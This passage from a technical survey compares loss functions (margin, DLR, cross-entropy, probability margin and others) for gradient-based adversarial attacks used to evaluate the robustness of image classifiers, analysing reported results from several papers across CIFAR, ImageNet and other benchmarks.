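where δ is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁵, that keeps exact ties in the sum. Classes below the target contribute nothing. In the example, cat and dog both contribute, so the attacker brightens both pixels and succeeds in two steps.

With this loss, the prediction changed back and forth less often, and APGD found on average between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples than with other losses, depending on the dataset and model. In sets of 10,000 attempts on one model with a budget of 16/255, APGD found an average of 363 adversarial examples with this loss that it missed with the strict margin, and 86 with the strict margin that it missed with this loss. The loss has no direct use in an untargeted attack, where a single wrong class has to have the highest logit, and Lin and colleagues use the ordinary margin there.

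### Imbalanced gradients

Even when it pursues the right class, an attack on M may move in a poor direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, attribute this to the two parts of the gradient, ∇z_r from the runner-up and −∇z_y from the true class. If they point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger one determines the direction of the step. In their illustration, with two classes and one input value, the true class's logit falls steeply as the input increases. The attack therefore increases the input and ends at a correctly classified point, although the misclassified points lie in the other direction, where the runner-up's logit rises.

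Imbalance alone cannot cause this failure. In a linear classifier with two classes, following ∇M leads to the highest value of M, however unequal the gradient's two parts are. The larger part sends the attack in the wrong direction only if its influence fades or reverses further from the starting point, so the problem is a local maximum of M, which depends on curvature.

Ma and colleagues measure imbalance with a ratio computed from the pixels at which the two parts have opposite signs. They add up the absolute entries of ∇M over the pixels where the runner-up's part is larger, do the same for the pixels where the true class's part is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Here is an example with four pixels:

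| Pixel | ∇z_r | −∇z_y | ∇M | Larger part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 | true class |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | true class |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | runner-up |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | none, since the signs agree |

The sums are 5 for the true class and 1 for the runner-up, so the ratio is 5. This ratio describes only the current point and does not predict how much an attack will overestimate robustness. The defence MART had a higher ratio than the defence Sense, but the new attack improved on the best existing untargeted attack by 1.4 percentage points on MART and 6.4 on Sense.

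The Margin Decomposition attack has two stages. In the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attacker follows only one part of the margin, raising z_r in one restart and lowering z_y in the next. This is meant to move the image away from the region where one part misleads the search. The remaining 80 steps maximise M as usual. Each stage starts with a step size of 2ε and reduces it smoothly towards zero.

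Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 17 defences for CIFAR-10. On six of them, it lowered robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best of four untargeted attacks did, and they call these six susceptible to imbalanced gradients. The largest differences, between 5.3 and 6.4 points, were on Sense, Adv-Interp and Bilateral.

These gains mostly disappear when the comparison includes attacks that try every class. Adv-Interp, which trains on smoothed labels, is the most striking case:

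| Attack on Adv-Interp | Following the runner-up | Each class in turn |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the plain margin | 73.12% | 66.30% |
| APGD on the DLR loss | 52.87% | 37.53% |
| Margin Decomposition | 45.07% | 37.54% |

When each attack tries every class, targeted DLR and Margin Decomposition are equally strong. Across all 17 defences, an ensemble containing Margin Decomposition never beat AutoAttack by more than 0.40 points. Researchers who already run AutoAttack would therefore gain little from the ensemble, but relying on PGD alone could lead them to overestimate the robustness of Adv-Interp by more than 35 points.

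The table also raises doubts about the explanation. APGD and Margin Decomposition both start with steps of 2ε, while the MultiTargeted run in the first row used fixed steps of 0.8/255, about a tenth of ε. Much of the difference may therefore come from longer steps, which can move an image past a local maximum regardless of what caused the maximum. Ma and colleagues themselves found that longer initial steps made their attack stronger.

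Other results support the decomposition more directly. On four defences, including Adv-Interp, 20-step PGD was stronger when it raised z_r alone than when it maximised M. Ma and colleagues also tried the two-stage losses in SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, without changing the number of iterations or samples. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp, from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense.

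A suspected common cause of the imbalance is label smoothing, a training method that assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes and so pushes their logits towards one another. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under the Margin Decomposition attack hardly changed, going from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain under PGD therefore did not reflect a real improvement in robustness, and the imbalance ratio also rose.

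Cross-entropy has the same problem. PGD on cross-entropy left Adv-Interp with 73.05% accuracy, almost the same as PGD on the margin loss. On the affected models, it performed about as well as an attack that only lowered the true class's logit, z_y. This is probably because cross-entropy gives similar weights to wrong classes with similar logits, so their gradients partly cancel and the gradient of z_y dominates.

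It is not yet known whether imbalance is the cause or only accompanies another problem. Label smoothing could also weaken PGD by leaving many wrong classes nearly tied, which makes the choice of runner-up unreliable. Trying each class in turn did help on Adv-Interp. Ma and colleagues varied the length of the first stage between 5 and 50 steps and found that about 20 worked best, but they did not report a run without that stage. A run that maximised M for all 100 steps, with the same long initial steps and the same number of restarts, would separate the effect of the decomposition from the effect of step size.

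## The scale of the logits and normalised margins

Multiplying every logit of a classifier by 100 changes no prediction, but it changes the cat picture's margin from −1 to −100. Croce and Hein object to the margin loss because they think an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. Their DLR loss avoids this by dividing the margin by another gap between logits. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, writing that scale dependence can make the margin loss fail badly on networks with exceptionally large logits.

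The objection is mostly mistaken for PGD. Normalised margins find many more adversarial examples on a few networks, but this is because the division changes the gradient's direction.

### What rescaling does to the search

If every logit is multiplied by a constant c > 0, the runner-up class doesn't change and the gradient of M becomes c∇M. Sign steps and normalised steps both remove the factor c, so from the same starting point the attack generates the same sequence of images and succeeds on the same inputs. APGD also behaves identically, because a positive factor doesn't change the order of the loss values.

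This holds in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer a small enough c makes gradient entries round to zero. An entry of 0.002 rounds to zero in half precision at c = 10⁻⁵, but in single precision only when c is below about 10⁻⁴². Rounding hardly matters when c is neither extremely small nor extremely large. Among these values, if c is a power of two, scaling changes only the exponent of each number, so even the rounding errors are the same.

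Scale also matters to an optimiser that uses the gradient's size. In plain gradient ascent, which adds α∇M to the image, multiplying the logits by c has the same effect as multiplying the step size α by c. The Adam optimiser is less sensitive because it divides each gradient entry by a running average of its size, which nearly cancels a constant c. But when Xie and colleagues used Adam in place of the sign step on six robust networks, the margin attack was weaker, leaving accuracy between 0.64 and 1.15 percentage points higher.

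Networks with very large logits show no sign of the predicted failure. The logit gaps in the Atzmon network run into the thousands, yet the best margin attack reduced its accuracy to about 40.0%, compared with about 44.5% for the best DLR attack. Schwinn and colleagues single out a network by Mustafa and colleagues for its large logits. In their test, APGD reduced that network's accuracy to 19.12% with cross-entropy, 0.10% with the margin loss and 0.05% with DLR.

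They also tested two networks whose logits are close to zero. On the first, by Jin and Rinard, attacks with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 47.78%, while attacks with DLR reduced it to 21.33%. On the second, by Pang and colleagues, the margin loss was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 55.44%, compared with 56.28% for DLR. Small logits alone therefore cannot explain DLR's advantage on the first network.

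### The DLR loss and its gradient

The difference of logits ratio is

DLR = M / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat picture, DLR is −1/3. Multiplying the logits by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither. DLR is positive exactly when M is, so it has the same guarantee at its maximum. On a correctly classified image, it lies between −1 and 0.

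Write s for the class with the third-largest logit, and ρ for −DLR, which is the true class's lead over the runner-up divided by its lead over s. On a correctly classified image, the quotient rule gives

∇DLR = [ ∇z_r − (1 − ρ) ∇z_y − ρ ∇z_s ] / (z_y − z_s)

The bracket also equals (1 − ρ) ∇M + ρ (∇z_r − ∇z_s), so DLR's direction is a weighted average of the margin gradient and the direction that raises the runner-up relative to the third class. The denominator z_y − z_s is positive, so it does not affect a sign step or a normalised step.

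The last two terms of the average come from differentiating the denominator. If the program treated the denominator as a constant, the gradient would be a positive multiple of ∇M, and PGD on DLR would take the same steps as PGD on the margin loss.

For the cat picture, ρ is 1/3. The table gives the coefficients of the three logit gradients, scaled so that dog's is 1.

| Loss | dog (runner-up) | cat (true class) | truck (third) |
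|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 1 | −1.14 | +0.14 |
| margin | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| DLR | 1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

Cross-entropy raises the third logit, the margin loss ignores it and DLR lowers it.

### When lowering the third logit helps

An attack can increase DLR without getting any closer to an error. If the truck logit fell from −1 to −4 and the other two stayed the same, DLR would rise from −0.33 to −0.17, while M would stay at −1.

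Lowering the third logit can even move the image away from the boundary. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the dog logit by 0.1 and the truck logit by 1. The margin gradient is +0.1, so a margin attack brightens the pixel. The DLR gradient has the sign of 0.1 − 0.33, which is negative, so a DLR attack darkens the pixel. Darkening it lowers the dog logit to 0.9 and the truck logit to −2, which improves DLR to −0.275 but worsens M to −1.1.

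DLR is also greedier than the margin loss. In the earlier example of a runner-up that cannot win, a DLR attack would move in the same wrong direction as the margin attack. The slope would be steeper because that direction also lowers the truck logit.

The third logit is more likely to be useful when the wrong classes have similar logits. With logits of 2 for the true class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the next two, ρ is 0.95. The attack then mostly raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the third class's, and the gradient of the true class's logit has a weight of only 0.05. This may stop the search from switching between classes that are nearly tied. It also helps if the gradient of the true class's logit is misleading, as Ma and colleagues suspect it is on some defences. As the image approaches the boundary, ρ falls to zero and the DLR direction becomes the margin direction.

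For an attack on a chosen class t, Croce and Hein change the denominator:

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

With the original denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 on every correctly classified image whose target class has the third-largest logit, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator requires at least four classes.

The loss can also improve when the true class's logit rises, if the target is far behind. Suppose the cat picture has a fourth class, ship, with a logit of −2, and the attack aims at ship. The loss is −4/3.5, or −1.14. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 3 would improve the loss to −5/4.5, or −1.11, even though ship would be further behind. The gradient pushes the true class's logit up whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third and fourth highest logits. On CIFAR-10, this is normally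 the case for seven of the nine targets at the start of the attack.

Targeted DLR with nine targets was nevertheless stronger than untargeted DLR with five restarts on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Part of the gain may come from the extra runs. The untargeted version was stronger on six of the nine MNIST models.

### Margin against DLR on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the margin loss with untargeted DLR on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They used the same attacks as on the Atzmon network: APGD, and PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum. Taking the best result for each loss, they found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They concluded that DLR is more stable. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the two losses hardly differed.

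The 5-point limit applies only to the best result for each loss. At a fixed step of ε/10 on the Atzmon network, PGD left 40.37% accuracy with the margin loss and 57.45% with DLR, a 17-point advantage for the margin loss. An attack that uses one step size chosen in advance could therefore fail badly with either loss.

Average accuracies under APGD also favour DLR, but only because of five CIFAR-10 models. The average over all 43 models was 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's advantage on the five models ranged from about 3 to 27 points, and without them the margin loss would be ahead by about 0.6 points on average. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, the averages were almost equal, at 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR.

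Later tests gave similar results. Schwinn and colleagues found the margin loss stronger than DLR on 16 of 19 CIFAR-10 models, by at most 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues found it stronger on 28 of 29 models with plain PGD. DLR's extra term therefore slightly weakens the attack on the typical robust network.

The five exceptions come from four training methods: Bilateral (two models), Adv-Interp, Sense and FeaScatter. Ma and colleagues' two-stage losses also made large gains on all four, which suggests that these methods share something that makes a search on the plain margin difficult.

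### The Wang and Zhang models

The largest gap is on one of the two Bilateral models, which Wang and Zhang published in 2019. The two models classify 92.80% and 92.82% of unperturbed images correctly. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for robust accuracy under PGD without momentum.

| Step size | First model, margin | First model, DLR | Second model, margin | Second model, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
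| ε/10 | 59.93% | 61.40% | 66.49% | 54.84% |
| ε/4 | 58.42% | 53.79% | 65.86% | 49.01% |
| 2ε | 52.56% | 38.23% | 56.71% | 35.15% |

The scale of the logits cannot explain these gaps, because multiplying M by a positive factor leaves its sign steps unchanged, even if the factor varies from image to image or from step to step. All the attacks in the table use fixed steps, so APGD's comparisons of loss values do not affect the results. Apart from rounding and random starts, only the gradient of DLR's denominator can make the two attacks differ. Random starts are unlikely to account for much of a gap of 21 points.

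It is less clear why the extra term helps so much. Croce and Hein suggest that the longest step probably succeeds because these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient search, so that an "informed random search" does better. A sign step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one end of it, so PGD with this step jumps between corners of the allowed region and uses the gradient at each corner to choose the next one.

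Random search cannot be the whole explanation, because both losses were used with the same long steps. Increasing the step size from ε/10 to 2ε lowered accuracy on the two models by 23 and 20 points with DLR, but by 7 and 10 points with the margin loss. On the first model, DLR had no advantage at the shortest step. Its directions seem useful mainly when the attack takes long steps.

One possibility is that the true class's gradient steers the search in a poor direction and DLR reduces that gradient's weight. This would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that, on four defences, raising the runner-up's logit alone was a stronger attack than maximising M. It would also require the wrong classes' logits to be close together on these networks, so that ρ is large. Alternatively, lowering the third logit may keep the attack aimed at one class. Running PGD along ∇z_r − (1 − ρ) ∇z_y could distinguish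 the two explanations, because this direction reduces the true class's weight without including the third class's gradient.

An attack can break these models without using the third logit. FAB uses the gaps between the true class's logit and the others, along with the gradients of those gaps. Its untargeted version left 33.51% accuracy on the first model and 31.82% on the second, lower than any untargeted DLR attack. The logit differences therefore contain the information an attacker needs, but PGD on M uses it poorly. Running targeted DLR against nine target classes in turn also helped, leaving 33.61% and 29.73% accuracy.

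### The probability margin

The Probability Margin Attack of Xie and colleagues uses the loss

P = p_r − p_y

The softmax normalises P too. With two classes, P is an increasing function of M and gives the same steps. With more, Xie and colleagues show that its gradient combines those of two cross-entropy objectives, −log p_y and log p_r, with weights p_y and p_r. Since these two gradients add up to ∇M, the formula can also be written as

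∇P = p_r ∇M + (p_y − p_r) ∇CE

The weight of the cross-entropy gradient is the true class's lead in probability. While the classifier is confident, every wrong class influences the attack. As the image nears the boundary, the lead shrinks to zero and the attack follows the margin gradient alone. For the cat picture, truck's coefficient is +0.04 on the scale of the earlier table, between 0 for the margin loss and 0.14 for cross-entropy.

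The 29 models on which Xie and colleagues compared the two margins are among the highest-ranked on RobustBench. These are the average robust accuracies under 100 steps of PGD:

| Dataset | Models | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

The probability margin's lead over the logit margin grows from about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. This would make sense if the benefit comes from considering more classes early in the search, since the runner-up is more likely to be a poor target when there are 999 wrong classes than when there are nine.

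These results count against the view that a good attack loss should be independent of scale, because P depends on scale more than M does. Multiplying the logits by a large constant changes the weights in P's gradient and eventually saturates the softmax, as with cross-entropy. The 29 models are all adversarially trained, so their logits are probably moderate, but P would be a risky choice on a network like Atzmon's.

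P is not the strongest loss in their experiments either. MIFPE, the cross-entropy loss that Yu and Xu rescale at every step, left lower accuracy than P under plain PGD on 28 of the 29 models, usually by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The exception was an ImageNet model that mixes two classifiers, where MIFPE left 62.53% accuracy and P left 59.20%.

The full Probability Margin Attack adds the two-stage schedule from Margin Decomposition. It maximises one of the two terms of P for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then P itself. According to the paper's formulas, a single run starts by lowering p_y, which gives the same sign steps as ordinary cross-entropy. The attack reduced accuracy further than Margin Decomposition on all 29 models, by 0.01 to 0.55 points, so replacing the logits with probabilities helps even when the schedule is the same. It came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on every model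 and took about 3% as long.

Xie and colleagues also combined their attack with a nine-target APGD attack, using either targeted DLR or the plain margin. The two losses gave results within 0.05 points of each other on the ten CIFAR-10 models, so DLR's denominator seems to make little difference in targeted runs on these models.

### Jitter and the scale-invariant attack

Schwinn and colleagues' Jitter loss divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies them by 10 and applies the softmax. It then adds random noise to the resulting probabilities and measures their Euclidean distance from the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The noise is meant to make the attack try more classes. Once the model misclassifies the input, the loss also rewards smaller perturbations.

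APGD reduced accuracy more with Jitter than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on each of 19 CIFAR-10 models. Jitter beat the next best loss by 0.03 to 2.3 percentage points on 18 of them and by 13.8 points on the Jin and Rinard network. Schwinn and colleagues tuned Jitter's noise level for each model using 100 images, whereas the other losses had nothing to tune.

They added the components one at a time on the Jin and Rinard network. Accuracy was 52.34% with cross-entropy alone and fell to 18.29% when the logits were rescaled. Replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance made almost no difference (18.13%), and adding the noise lowered accuracy to 7.54%. Rescaling was the most important change for cross-entropy. When the logits are near zero, the softmax gives all the wrong classes similar weights, and rescaling restores the differences between them.

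Jitter's normalisation is sensitive to shifts in the logits, unlike DLR's. It changes the cat picture's logits to 10, 5 and −5, with a gap of 5 between cat and dog. Adding 100 to every logit before normalisation changes no prediction, but it reduces this gap to 0.1. The Euclidean distance can also rank points wrongly, as cross-entropy does. In Robey and colleagues' pair of points, the distance is 0.81 for the correctly classified point and only 0.72 for the misclassified one.

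*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* removes scale in another way. In most networks, a class's logit is the inner product of a weight vector and the previous layer's features, plus a bias. The attack, SI-PGD, keeps only the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplies it by a constant s and computes cross-entropy from the result. With s = 1, the scores of two classes can differ by at most 2, so in a two-class problem p_y cannot exceed about 0.88 and the softmax cannot saturate. A larger s allows larger differences, and above about 8.3 they can be large enough for p_y to round to 1 in single precision.

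The paper tested this on a TRADES model by multiplying the logits by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³. Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly with the factor, while accuracy under SI-PGD stayed stable. Accuracy under PGD on the margin loss should also stay stable, since these factors are far from the limits of single precision.

Discarding the lengths of the weight vectors can also change which class ranks first. Suppose the features have length 1 and the biases are zero. A class with a weight vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.4 has a logit of 0.8, and one with a weight vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.7 has a logit of 0.7. The network predicts the first class, but the second has the larger cosine. SI-PGD's loss can therefore indicate that an image is misclassified when the network still labels it correctly.

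## What comparisons on robust models show

In the largest test of both losses, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, giving each attack 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss. The gap was almost the same for the best fixed-step version of PGD, with 54.84% and 50.42%. The margin loss's lead of about 4.5 points comes mostly from a few unusual models. On most of the others, the two losses differ by about a point or less, and cross-entropy is sometimes stronger.

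### Five models behind the average

These are the five models with the largest differences under APGD:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 85.58% | 0.1% | 85 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 78.94% | 40.0% | 39 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 23.83% | 0.0% | 24 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | 55.91% | 44.1% | 12 |
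| FeaScatter, CIFAR-10 | 62.03% | 51.6% | 10 |

The five gaps add up to about 170 points and account for 4.0 points of the 4.5-point average lead across all 43 models. The first network alone accounts for 2.0 points. Over the other 38 models, the margin loss leads by an average of about 0.65 points. Much of that lead comes from five more models: the Atzmon MNIST network, the two Bilateral models, Adv-Interp and Sense. Without them, the average lead is about 0.2 points.

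The large gaps probably have more than one cause. On the Atzmon network, the softmax saturates and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The first Pang network shows a similar symptom, since seven cross-entropy attacks with very different step sizes all left its accuracy between 85.6% and 86.2%. On FeaScatter, by contrast, raising the step size of plain PGD from ε/10 to 2ε lowered accuracy from 67.38% to 57.31% with cross-entropy and from 55.98% to 48.59% with the margin loss. The gradients are therefore not zero, but they guide the search poorly with either loss. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 36.64%.

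Counting models gives the extreme cases less influence. Under APGD, the margin loss left lower accuracy on 25 of the 43 models and cross-entropy on 14, and the results were within 0.1 points on the other four. Cross-entropy's largest lead was 1.3 points, whereas the margin loss led by 10 points or more on five models. An attacker who knows nothing about a defence therefore risks far more by using only cross-entropy than by using only the margin loss.

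### Ordinary adversarially trained models

The next table shows seven CIFAR-10 models trained with standard adversarial training or a close variant. The first two result columns are for APGD with five restarts, and the last is for the full AutoAttack ensemble.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alayrac and colleagues | 59.86% | 61.1% | 56.03% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.56% | 45.6% | 44.04% |
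| Engstrom and colleagues | 51.52% | 51.9% | 49.25% |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.60% | 45.6% | 43.21% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.47% | 60.5% | 59.53% |
| TRADES | 55.08% | 53.9% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues | 56.76% | 55.1% | 53.42% |

Cross-entropy is the stronger loss on the Mądry model by about one percentage point, and the margin loss is stronger on TRADES by slightly more. One point is 100 of the 10,000 test images, which is too many for random starts to explain. Going from one start to five lowered accuracy under cross-entropy by only about 0.2 points on each model. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss on TRADES therefore lowered accuracy several times as much as adding four restarts.

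No simple rule based on the training method predicts which loss will be stronger. The Alayrac and Carmon models were both trained with additional unlabelled images, yet cross-entropy is stronger on one and the margin loss on the other. The size of the logits may be part of the explanation. When the wrong classes' logits are close together, cross-entropy spreads its gradient over more classes, including some that cannot become the model's top prediction. On TRADES, Yu and Xu made cross-entropy stronger than the margin loss by rescaling the logits at each step. If this explanation is right, the wrong classes' logits should be further apart on the Mądry model than on TRADES, which would be easy to measure.

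On several of these models, the attack misses more adversarial examples with either loss than switching to the other would find. For the Alayrac model, the lower of the two robust accuracies is still 3.8 points above AutoAttack's. For the Engstrom and Wong models, the gap is more than two points.

Step size can also matter more than the loss. On a network by Mustafa and colleagues, plain PGD with a step of ε/10 reduced accuracy to 17.04% with cross-entropy and 18.27% with the margin loss. With a step of 2ε, accuracy fell to 4.39% and 4.42%, respectively. However, Schwinn and colleagues found a gap of about 19 points between the two losses on a network from the same team. The two papers may have used different settings or different copies of the network, so neither result alone is reliable evidence about this defence.

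### Near-ties under the Euclidean norm

Croce and Hein ran the same comparison on six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, five on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5 and one on ImageNet with a budget of 3. These are the APGD results:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 74.65% | 74.49% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 69.60% | 70.06% |
| Rice and colleagues | 68.53% | 68.71% |
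| Rony and colleagues | 66.57% | 66.99% |
| Ding and colleagues | 66.19% | 66.54% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 31.5% | 30.7% |

Cross-entropy is stronger on four of the five CIFAR-10 models, but never by more than half a point. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images, so the 0.8-point difference amounts to only eight images.

A better loss could have improved the attack only slightly on most of these models. AutoAttack's results are less than one point below those of cross-entropy on four of the five CIFAR-10 models, and only 0.1 points below on two of them.

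Despite these near-ties, ℓ2 attacks may still fail in the ways seen under ℓ∞, because a saturated softmax would damage them too. None of the six models resembles the first Pang network or the Atzmon network. Under AutoAttack, five of them had accuracies within four points of the original claims, and the ImageNet model's was 6.8 points lower than claimed.

### Models with random components

Croce and Hein also tested models whose output varies from one run to the next. They compared cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss on these models but did not report the plain margin. Cross-entropy was stronger in all nine tests. The largest differences were on JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that also acts as an energy-based model of the images. At a budget of 8/255, the JEM-0 version kept 7.19% accuracy under cross-entropy and 12.63% under DLR. JEM-1 kept 9.15% and 13.85%, and JEM-10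 kept 11.69% and 15.88%.

One proposed explanation is that an attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class, which helps against a randomized model because causing a single error isn't enough.

This reasoning is generally sound, but it fits the JEM results poorly. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging gradients over several runs because the model's randomness has little influence, then reused the same images against JEM-1 and JEM-10. Cross-entropy's advantage is largest on JEM-0, at 5.4 points, and smallest on JEM-10, at 4.2, which would be surprising if random variation were the main cause.

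The result may also be due more to DLR's specific form than to margin losses in general. Suppose an attack on the cat picture has reached logits of 3 for dog, 1 for truck, 0 for ship and −1 for cat. The margin M is 4, and DLR is 4/3, or 1.33. If the dog logit falls to 2, M drops to 3 but DLR rises to 1.5. Once the correct class has fallen below third place, lowering the winning class's logit can therefore raise DLR. The plain margin without a cap always increases with the winning class's lead over the correct class, so it could do better than DLR on random models.

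On two other models in this test, attacks with different losses each succeeded on some inputs where the other failed. The models were versions of a defence by Yang and colleagues, for which Croce and Hein's ensemble consisted only of APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on DLR. On the version with adversarial training, accuracy was 30.1% under the cross-entropy attack, 31.9% under the DLR attack, and 26.3% when an input counted as correctly classified only if both attacks failed. On the version without adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 21.5%, 24.3% and 18.2%.

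### Newer models and a wider gap

Later robust models show a larger difference. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked eight wide residual networks from a 2023 paper on training with images from diffusion models. Each attack ran for 100 steps from one start. They too used DLR and did not test the plain margin. These are the results for the six ℓ∞ models:

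| Dataset | Classes | Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 1.87 |
| SVHN | 10 | WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 4.20 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 4.91 |

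On the two ℓ2 models, the gaps were only 0.59 and 0.43 points, again much smaller than under ℓ∞.

The plain margin would probably have done at least as well as DLR here. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) compared the two losses on 25 ℓ∞ models. PGD on the margin loss reduced accuracy more than PGD on DLR for every model, usually by less than one percentage point. This evidence is indirect because the models were older and the attack used a fixed step size.

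### Whether more classes favour the margin loss

In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results, the gap is more than twice as large on the datasets with 100 or 200 classes as on those with ten. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy gives the runner-up less weight when there are more wrong classes.

Antoniou and colleagues compared the plain margin loss with cross-entropy, running 100 sign steps of ε/4 from the unperturbed image so that random starts could not affect the result. The margin loss lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy did, by an average of 1.5 points on 15 CIFAR-10 models, 2.6 points on six CIFAR-100 models and 0.8 points on four ImageNet models. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the gap does not simply grow with the number of classes.

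These averages mix different training methods. For a fairer comparison, the next table shows each method on datasets with different numbers of classes. A positive number means the margin loss was stronger. The Rice figures and the CIFAR-10 figure for Wong come from Croce and Hein, and the others come from Antoniou and colleagues.

| Training method | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Gap with more classes |
|---|---|---|
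| Addepalli and colleagues | 4.1 | 4.8 (CIFAR-100) |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 3.0 | 2.9 (CIFAR-100) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.8 | 2.3 (CIFAR-100) |
| Rice and colleagues | 1.7 | 0.4 (CIFAR-100) |
| Engstrom and colleagues | −0.4 | 0.0 (ImageNet) |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.0 (ImageNet) |

Methods with a large gap on CIFAR-10 tend to have one on CIFAR-100 too, and the two methods with almost no gap on CIFAR-10 also have none on ImageNet. The training method seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes. The training method would also explain the low ImageNet average, since two of its four values come from the Engstrom and Wong models.

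Some of the pairs also differ in network size or training data. Three methods used the same architecture on both datasets. The gap grew from 0.8 to 2.3 points for Hendrycks and colleagues, but it changed by less than half a point for Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli and for Engstrom and colleagues. The gap more than doubled in the 2026 results, which also hold the architecture and the general training method fixed. The evidence that the number of classes affects the gap is therefore mixed. Where the gap grew, another difference between the datasets, such as their difficulty, could be responsible.

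The number of classes may matter less than how many of them have logits close to the highest. If 990 of ImageNet's wrong classes have very low logits, they contribute almost nothing to the cross-entropy gradient. Xie and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that more classes can also make the margin loss less effective, because the runner-up is then more likely to be a poor target.

### Attacks that use both losses in one run

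If the two losses break different images, an attacker can use both. Antoniou and colleagues divide one PGD run into equal stages and switch the loss between stages. In the two-stage version, the attacker takes 50 steps on cross-entropy and then 50 on the margin loss, starting the second stage where the first ended.

Alternating between cross-entropy and the margin loss beat the better of the two separate 100-step attacks on all 25 models. The average gain was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. On the Engstrom ImageNet model, PGD left 32.64% accuracy with each loss alone, but 30.00% when it alternated between them. Despite the equal scores, a substantial number of images could be broken by only one of the losses, or by neither on its own.

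A small example shows how the stages can help each other. Antoniou and colleagues use a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes:

z_1 = 0.3x_1 − 0.3x_2, z_2 = x_1 − 0.01x_2, z_3 = −0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2

The original input is (−0.45, −0.8), which belongs to class 1. They state an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, but with these numbers the nearest error is 0.50 away, so no attack could succeed. With a budget of 0.6, the example works as they describe:

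| Attack | Strongest wrong class at the end | Final M |
|---|---|---|
| none | class 2 | −0.55 |
| margin loss only | class 2 | −0.09 |
| cross-entropy only | class 3 | 0.07 |
| cross-entropy, then margin loss | class 3 | 0.12 |

Class 2 starts slightly ahead of class 3, so the margin attack targets class 2. But the attack cannot reach class 2, because the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is 0.72 away. Cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes nearly equal weights, 0.51 and 0.49. Class 3 has the longer gradient, so moving in the combined direction puts it ahead. The margin loss then targets class 3 and increases its lead.

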